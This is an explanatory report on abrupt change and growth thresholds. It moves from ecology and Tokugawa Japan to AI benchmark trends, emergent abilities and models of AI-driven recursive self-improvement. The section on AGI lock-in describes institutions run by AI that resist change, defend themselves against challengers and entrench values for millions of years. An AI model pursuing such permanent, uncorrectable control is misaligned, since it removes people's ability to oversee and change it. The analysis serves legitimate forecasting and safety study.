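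Removing an invader does not guarantee recovery. *Seabird population changes following mammal eradications on islands* (Brooke et al., 2018) covers 181 seabird populations after successful eradications, of which 151 were growing and 23 were declining. The median growth rate was about 12% a year, enough to double a colony in roughly six years. Some of these birds came from other islands, so recovery can depend on whether a healthy colony survives elsewhere.

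The rest of the ecosystem can recover too. On Hawadax, an island in the Aleutians, rats had eaten the shorebirds that feed on snails and limpets, so the snails and limpets multiplied and grazed down the seaweed. Managers killed the rats in 2008, and Kurle and colleagues (2021) found that 11 years later the shore resembled those of islands that had never had rats.

Removing one invader can also make things worse for a time. On Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, managers had eliminated the cats by about 2000. Rabbits then multiplied and stripped much of the vegetation. Researchers dispute how much of this was due to the loss of the cats and how much to the weakening of a virus that had controlled the rabbits. Managers later removed the rabbits, rats and mice, and plants began to recover.

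Extinction is the extreme case, because no change in outside conditions can bring back a species with no survivors. Guam lost both its flycatcher and its flightless rail to the brown tree snake. The two losses would have looked much the same to someone walking through Guam's forest in 1990, but only the rail's was reversible, because conservationists had taken some rails into captivity but no flycatchers. Descendants of those rails now live wild on nearby islands without snakes.

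### Japan's retreat from firearms

People sometimes give up a technology without losing the ability to make it. The usual example is Japan, which Noel Perrin describes in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns in 1543, Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades armies were using them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country, they restricted gun-making, and in Perrin's account the warrior class returned to the sword for more than two centuries.

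Historians have since challenged much of this story. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes villages with many guns, which farmers used to scare off or kill the boar and deer that ate their crops. Domains also kept arsenals, and gunnery schools continued to teach. Japan had almost no wars between 1638 and the mid-nineteenth century, so armies had little reason to buy more guns or improve them. Peace under a single dominant government explains most of the decline, with no need to assume that Japan decided as a nation to renounce firearms.

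The retreat was therefore partial, and it lasted only while no rival threatened Japan. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese governments bought and built modern weapons within a few years. The case is some evidence that a state can limit a military technology when it faces no serious competitor, but little evidence that competing states could.

### Whether advanced AI could make values permanent

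Institutions change partly because leaders die, successors reinterpret what the founders wanted, subjects rebel and rivals invade. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of work people do, would make it possible to remove these causes of change. An institution could then pursue the same values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this would be feasible, not that it is likely or desirable.

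The argument that AGI could make an institution last assumes that AGI could run and defend it without human staff. The AI workers would not age, and a new one could be an exact copy of an old one. If AI always needed human help with some essential task, the institution would still depend on people who could change their minds or refuse.

They also argue that digital storage can preserve information almost perfectly. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, and a machine compares the copies every year and restores the majority value. With 11 copies, at least six would have to fail in the same year to cause a lasting error, which would happen about once in 2.3 billion years. A long text needs more copies. This assumes that copies fail independently, but a flaw in the machine that compares them could corrupt them all at once.

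A perfectly preserved text can still be ambiguous, as disputes over old constitutions show. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could store whole minds, such as detailed simulations of its founders' brains, and consult them about cases nobody had foreseen. This would help only if such simulations are possible. A founder revived after a million years might also have to learn so much about the new situation that their values changed.

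The most uncertain premise is that designers could make AI systems pursue the stored values faithfully. Nobody has solved this problem, known as the alignment problem, for systems as capable as AGI. If it has a solution, copies of a system could check one another, and the institution could reset any system whose goals had drifted. Otherwise, AI might still produce a lasting state, but one its founders didn't intend.

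Finally, the institution must be able to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defeat any challenger. Like the Tokugawa shoguns, it would face no serious rival. Without such dominance, institutions that spent more on growth and less on their founders' values might overtake it. It could change its methods to keep up, but that wouldn't help if its values were holding it back.

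Karnofsky had made a similar claim in his essays on why this century might be the most important in history. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he admitted that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and was backed only by some informal notes by Riedel, not an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* filled much of that gap, but its argument still concerns machines and institutions that don't exist.

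Experience could not show in advance that an institution would last a million years. For an even chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk of collapse would have to average below about 1 in 1.4 million, but a century without a collapse would still be compatible with a yearly risk of almost 3%. Values could still last far longer than ever before without lasting nearly a million years. An institution with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would have an even chance of lasting about 7,000 years, longer than any government so far.

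## Jumps and kinks in measured AI capability

An institution run by AGI is hypothetical, but researchers have measured existing AI systems for years, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Anyone can search a chart of the best scores for jumps and kinks, as AI Impacts did with ships and explosives. But every benchmark has a floor and a ceiling. A model that scores 0% could be far from solving the tasks or close to it, and once several models score almost 100%, their scores no longer show which is more capable.

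### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI gets round this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method assumes that each model has a single overall ability θ, and that each benchmark has a difficulty b and a steepness a. The model's expected score is then

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses the same equation for a smaller index of mathematical ability. Here are the expected scores on an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 140 and steepness 0.2.

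| Ability | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Equal steps in ability produce very unequal steps in the score. Epoch AI estimates the ability of each model, and the difficulty and steepness of each test, that best reproduce the models' actual scores. Two models from different years can then be placed on the same scale even if they were never given the same test, as long as other models' results link their tests.

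The units are arbitrary, like degrees Celsius. Epoch AI sets the scale by defining Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as 150. All other scores move a little when it adds results. GPT-4, for example, went from 125.8 in one edition to 126.2 in a later one.

### Why the kink in April 2024 may include a jump

Epoch AI first looked for a change in the pace of progress across 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. It fitted two connected straight lines to the records and tried 5,000 dates for the point where they meet. The date that fitted best was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, an acceleration that Epoch AI rounds to 90%.

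The acceleration is more certain than its size or date. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the estimated date of the kink ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. In a similar set of trials, a two-line model beat a one-line model 80–90% of the time, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters.

However, Epoch AI required the two lines to meet where the slope changes. A fit with this constraint can show only a kink, not a jump, so it is not evidence that there was no jump.

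The date of the corner is also a little odd. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, five months after the corner. A later Epoch AI analysis separated the two kinds of model and found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year and the best of the others by 6. In September 2024, a straight line through the reasoning models' scores is already about 5 points above a line through the others' scores, and the two meet only if the reasoning line is extended back to around February. If the real change was a small jump followed by a faster rise, a fitted line with no jump in it would show the faster rise starting too early.

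*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* supports this reading. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later data. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best, with a one-off jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for the reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact shape is still uncertain.

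The jump was small by the standards of technological history. It was 5 points, less than a year of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year, and AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress.

The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions companies have not been training them for. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a real change of pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can reward models for correct ones. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

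A kink in the scores also need not be a kink in capability itself. The equation determines how far apart two scores are, and the step from 150 to 160 may not be the same amount of improvement as the step from 120 to 130. If equal improvements earn more points near the top of the scale, steady progress would look like acceleration.

### Models since the kink

Epoch AI's first analysis ended in December 2025, so later models test its faster line. The table starts from GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150, and adds 15.5 points a year.

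| Model | Released | Faster line | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.3 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.9 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.0 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 163.0 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166.6 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 169.4 | 174 |

The line fits the scores very closely until June. The last two scores come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and date from after Epoch AI changed its statistical method. That change moved the scores of recent models by only about a point on average. Astra is above the line, but within the usual uncertainty of about 3 points either way. Fable 5.2 is outside that range, at between 4 and 5 points above the line, which equals nearly four months of progress even at the faster rate. Bogaart and colleagues also find it above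 trend, but caution that it is "just one data point".

The capability trend for Anthropic's models may have a second kink. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, analyzed the models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the index. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier rate already includes the acceleration of 2024.

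Here too, whether progress looks like a jump or a kink depends on which models are on the chart. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one step up at Claude Mythos, a model from the spring of 2026, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. In his view, the unreleased models rule out this reading because they continue the steeper rise. Outsiders can't check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

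A single company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best public model was about 3 points behind the record in early October 2025, and Fable 5.2 now holds the record. But Anthropic's public models have gained 27 points since then, so catching up can explain only a small part of the increase.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. METR first times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

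The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated pace depends on the starting year. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days for the full series from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The last column below extends each rate for two years from a horizon of five hours.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after two years |
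|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 66 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 240 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1,470 hours |

The forecasts range from less than two weeks to about nine months of work, at 40 hours a week. Steady exponential growth would give the same doubling time from any starting year, so the figures suggest that growth has sped up. They don't distinguish a kink from a gradual acceleration or a jump early in the shorter period, because all three would make the later trend steeper.

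The shorter trends also rely on fewer models. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, says METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 came from only six data points. The post predicts growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Companies have recently increased their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, and they can't keep raising its share of their computing budgets for long. Epoch AI also found a kink in METR's data, but dated it to October 2024 and estimated a speed-up of 40%, less than half the acceleration in Epoch's own index.

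Most of METR's tasks are too short to measure the newest models reliably. The visualisation group Globaia charts the horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026, and notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. To locate the horizon, the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks around that length, but few of its tasks take people more than two working days. If it had only four such tasks, one extra success would raise the measured success rate on them by 25 percentage points. Any horizon beyond the longest tasks is extrapolated entirely from the fitted curve.

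Estimates of shorter horizons are also quite uncertain. An earlier version of METR's measure put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, with a range from 109 to 1,225. A model could double the record without clearly leaving the old trend, so only a very large jump would be obvious from one measurement.

### The leap on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on a single benchmark can rise much faster. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles with no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal as they play. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

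These three scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. A chart that mixed scores from the two harnesses would show an even larger jump, partly caused by the change of harness.

A steady rise in general ability, from 155 to 161.6 to 169 on the Epoch index, could account for much of the leap across the three models on the standard harness. If ARC-AGI-3 behaved like the imaginary benchmark above, but with a steepness of about 0.4 and a difficulty of about 168, those abilities would produce the first and last models' scores. But the same curve would give Opus 5 only about 7%, and it scored 30%. Either something more specific to these puzzles also improved, or the assumption of one overall ability is too simple.

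### How a pass-or-fail test creates a leap

Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and mistakes are independent, its chance of completing the task is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 99% per step, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The table shows a model whose error rate halves every year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
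| Steps right | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Whole task right | 0.5% | 8% | 28% | 53% | 73% |

The model improves at a constant rate. Someone grading individual steps would report slow progress from an already high level, while someone grading whole tasks would report that a useless model had become useful in three years. Both would be correct, but an employer who needs the whole task done would care more about the second result.

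If a model can notice and repair its mistakes on real tasks, its success rate doesn't always collapse as the tasks get longer. Models can also get better at repairing mistakes, which would raise success on long tasks faster than single-step accuracy suggests.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this effect in connection with model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could barely do three-digit addition, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion. Such abilities worried people because they could not be predicted from the results of smaller models.

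Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharpness often came from the scoring. An addition problem counts as wrong if a single digit is wrong, so it works like the task with 50 steps. When they gave models credit for getting closer to the right answer, performance improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules. One gave no credit unless the answer matched exactly, and the other gave none unless the right option was the model's first choice. They also made image-recognition networks look emergent by choosing a harsh enough rule.

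Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, noticing that on some tasks small models assigned increasing probability to the right answers well before their scores rose above chance. They doubted that scoring explained everything, because some abilities also appeared suddenly on tests without long answers. Du and colleagues (2024) later partly supported them in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by how well they predicted text, and found that performance on some tests stayed at chance until prediction passed a certain level, even under smoother scoring.

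Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a sudden jump in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model. But a smooth measure helps forecasters only if they know how it relates to the ability they care about. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a way to track progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls gradually as models improve. A forecaster could extend that curve accurately and still not know when a model will be able to complete a 50-step task.

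### Abrupt learning during training

Comparing finished models of different sizes can't show how any one of them learned. Researchers who follow a single model through training sometimes see an abrupt change. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on simple algorithmic tasks. Their error barely changed for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

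But the networks were changing during the plateau. They learned an easy part of the task first and tended to repeat themselves in their answers. Meanwhile their attention, the mechanism that picks out which parts of the input matter, slowly moved towards the right pattern. The error fell once the pattern was nearly complete. As in the lake whose valley flattened while the water stayed clear, the usual measurement did not show most of the change. These were small networks with narrow tasks, although Gopalani and Hu saw similar repetition early in the training of real language models.

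Luck also affects whether a model learns an ability at all, because training starts from random numbers set by a seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models many times with different seeds. On some tasks, models of the same size either learned the ability well or hardly learned it, and the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. These patterns also appeared under continuous measures of error, so harsh scoring did not cause them.

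Suppose the chance of learning some ability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% for five sizes of model. The average over many seeds rises in a straight line. But a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean switch, where all the models below some size fail and all the larger ones succeed. A second researcher could well find the switch at a different size. Neither switch would be a threshold at which the ability becomes possible, since even the smallest model sometimes learns it.

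Seeds don't always matter so much. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of language models, ten for each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Apart from a few outliers, training generally went very similarly across seeds. The split between success and failure may therefore be limited to certain abilities, though the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

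If many abilities appear suddenly but at different times, their average will still rise gradually, like the average of the ten lakes that each jumped at a different nutrient level. The Epoch index could therefore stay on its trend line even if a particular ability, such as breaking into computers, went from absent to reliable between one model and the next. Repeating the training with other random seeds would show how much of such a jump was luck, but companies can seldom afford to do this with their largest models.

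## Whether AI that improves AI crosses a growth threshold

A new model might suddenly be able to break into computers or do AI research. AI research could speed up the development of all other abilities. If AI systems could improve AI, and each improvement made them better at finding the next, progress might accelerate without more people or computers.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could then design even better ones. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, but that depends on several further assumptions.

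### What the argument needs

To cross a growth threshold, AI would have to do nearly the whole job of an AI researcher, because any task left to people can hold up the rest. If AI did half the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the other half, research would go only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The psychologist Gary Marcus doubts that AI is close to doing the whole job. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, he argues that human-level AI will take new ideas, and that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control.

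Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect AI research to be easier to automate than most work because it happens on computers, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own workflows well. The paper has about 20 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

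The automated researchers would also have to supply far more effort than people do now. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). In one set of tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. The same computers could therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models. Many of these researchers would also duplicate each other's work, and even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

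For AI that improves AI to cross a growth threshold, extra effort must produce improvements faster than they become harder to find. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated the returns from reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence as an open question. He took the evolution from apes to humans as evidence against sharply diminishing returns, though natural selection works very differently from research.

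Finally, research must not run short of anything else, such as computing power, data or time. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built a model in which AI gradually takes over tasks in research and the wider economy while investment in chips keeps growing. He estimated a 50% chance that AI would take less than three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive tasks to all of them. This estimate depended heavily on how much more computing power AI would need to do all the tasks than to do a fifth of them, which was largely a guess.

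Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research non-profit, which published papers in 2025 on whether the loop could run on better software alone. New software can go into use almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated a 60% chance that an explosion driven by software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

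### Deriving the threshold

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of work of a given quality that a fixed set of computers can do, and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how strongly research effort affects the pace of improvement. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

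Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, E^λ/A^β. If effort doubles once and then stays constant, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^λ, then falls as the remaining ideas get harder to find. It returns to its old level once efficiency has doubled λ/β times. This ratio is r, the number of doublings in software efficiency that one doubling of research effort produces.

When people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of hardware can run. Research effort, E, is then proportional to software efficiency, A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1.

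Suppose effort counts in full, so that λ = 1, and r = 1.25. Then β is 0.8, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4 months, the next three take about 3.5, 3.0 and 2.6 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 31 months, as in the hyperbolic growth described earlier. If r is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last, and the total time grows without limit.

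| Months since the start | 4 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at r = 1.25 | 2 | 2.9 | 12 | 1,800 | 48 million |
| Efficiency at r = 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 | 181 |
| Efficiency at r = 0.8 | 2 | 2.7 | 6 | 21 | 34 |

After six months the fast path is only 8% ahead of the slow one, a gap too small to detect because published estimates of how much AI software has been improving each year range from about threefold to tenfold. After a year the fast path is about twice as far along as the slow one, and after two years nearly a hundred times as far.

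Software keeps improving on both sides of this threshold, and r determines whether the pace rises or falls. By contrast, an invading species or a reactor's chain reaction dies out below its threshold.

The value of r also doesn't determine how fast the loop starts. If automation multiplied research effort by ten at the start, each efficiency gain at r = 0.8 would take a tenth as long. A thousandfold gain would take about 10 months instead of 8 years, with the pace falling throughout. An r below 1 therefore rules out runaway growth, but not a very large burst.

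Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of research labour, because A measures efficiency, not intelligence. Hutter (2012) similarly distinguished an explosion in speed from one in intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?* Ord regards the efficiency model as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

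### What would end the fast path

Real software could not become 48 million times as efficient, as it does in the table, and then keep improving forever. Any task takes some minimum number of operations, and a chip can do only so many per second. As software approaches these limits, r must fall below 1. Nobody knows how high the ceiling is, but if it were a thousand times today's efficiency, software would reach it in about 23 months with r at 1.25 and in about eight years with r at 0.8.

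Growth also can't become infinitely fast if each trip round the loop takes a minimum amount of time. A better training method helps only after someone has used it to train a model, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and proves that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

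Growth can be extremely fast even if the generation time is fixed. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its current value. Capability then grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, which takes 15 months at three months a generation. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity in finite time and the stepwise version does not, but the difference would hardly matter to people living through it.

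Companies can shorten the delay in the feedback loop in which AI improves AI by improving a model after its main training run or by making training more efficient. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models this delay, along with the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of improvement. On this view, the effects of a strong loop with a long delay could take a while to become noticeable.

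### Estimates of r

The main estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who compared past progress in three subfields of AI research with the number of people publishing in them. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates of r fell between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes the slow path (r below 1).

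Chan and colleagues used the averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Each doubling would take 24% less time than the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The estimate assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

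A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Jones assumed that the pace would less than double, because researchers get in each other's way. Setting λ to 1 with the same r stretches the 17 months to about 23. Alternatively, if efficiency is only tripling each year at the start, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the 17 months become about 29. Either change would delay the acceleration, but an r below 1 would prevent it.

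The estimates of r may be too high, because computing power grew enormously over the same period and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Other errors could make the estimates too low. For example, most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run. They also measure how efficiently companies can train a model, although the number of AI systems doing research depends more directly on how efficiently companies can run one. Counting authors is also only a rough measure of research effort, because advances often come from neighbouring fields.

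Some critics point to signs that ideas in AI are getting harder to find. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach this conclusion from their model, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. This trend makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. Ideas also get harder to find in the example with r = 1.25, but not fast enough to cancel the growth in the number of AI researchers.

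### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

AI researchers learn much of what they know by running experiments. If hardware stayed fixed, a million automated researchers would have to share the computers that a few thousand people use now. Experiments already take up most of the computing power that companies use for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power went into final training runs in 2024.

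The dispute is mostly about how large experiments must be to be useful. If small experiments show what will work in a large model, better software reduces the compute each one needs, so automated researchers can run more of them. But if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Better algorithms wouldn't solve this, because they would increase the effective size of the experiments and the training runs together.

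In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power, using changes in the relative price of the two, but their results were inconclusive. Researchers can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might find better ways to do this. But some important ideas barely help at small scale. Transformers, for example, give large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains with little.

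Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme example. Let T be training compute, the computing power used to train a model, and suppose capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. But past algorithms may have worked best at large scale only because companies were building ever larger computers and looked for ideas to suit them. With fixed hardware, AI researchers would look for different ideas.

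A company could test this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of people. Alternatively, they suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the stock of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. But in programming and mathematics, models can learn from those of their own attempts that pass a check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this matters for the loop because AI research is mostly code that a computer can test. Biology offers far fewer quick checks. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues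 more broadly that becoming good at solving problems requires a supply of them, which only slow, costly work in the real world provides. If so, the loop could produce a superb AI researcher long before it produced an AI that was good at everything.

Even within AI research, AI could run out of things to improve. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing. Training then needs about half as much computing power, and there is no further gain until AI improves the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots picking apples in an orchard, because the agents so far seem to find mainly the easiest improvements.

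### How much AI research AI already does

Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which have commercial reasons to look advanced and are the only ones with the full data. All the figures in this table are self-reported.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of approved code that AI wrote | low single digits, January 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic: share of research and development that AI leads | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
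| Anthropic: how often Claude's research decisions beat people's | 50%, models of 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| OpenAI: daily spending on coding agents by the median researcher | near zero, February 2026 | about $600, late August 2026 |

The second row is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. It counts work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. By Amdahl's law, if that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with much of the other 74%, so the real effect could be larger.

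The spending figures come from an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) describes. He guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending measures how much researchers use the agents, which is only indirect evidence of how much the agents help them.

Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the amount of code written. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but people now have to review all that code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has become the company's bottleneck. The models' skills are also uneven. They beat people on some optimisation problems even when the people have between 8 and 40 hours to work, but GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers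 can complete.

Researchers cannot reliably judge how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment published in 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, though the programmers believed they had worked faster. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate.

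In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's test results, found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. METR's October assessment, discussed in the previous section, estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up to 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a range that extends well above 2. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If that is right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, so its report is stronger evidence than the company's own statements, but the 80% is still a guess.

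Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025, and he concludes that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full recursive self-improvement as AI that can build its own successor entirely, and a doubled pace doesn't require that. A pace that doubles and then stays there is a kink rather than an explosion, in which the pace would keep rising.

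### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop before full automation, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return on research effort, the same idea as r, which they set at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how many index points a model gains from more efficient software, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold improvement. The third is how much one extra index point adds to research effort, which must be at least 15% to meet the condition.

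The available evidence suggests each point adds less than the threshold requires. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If Anthropic's staff were right about the fourfold gain, each of the 16 points added about 9% to productivity. A gain of roughly tenfold would have reached the threshold.

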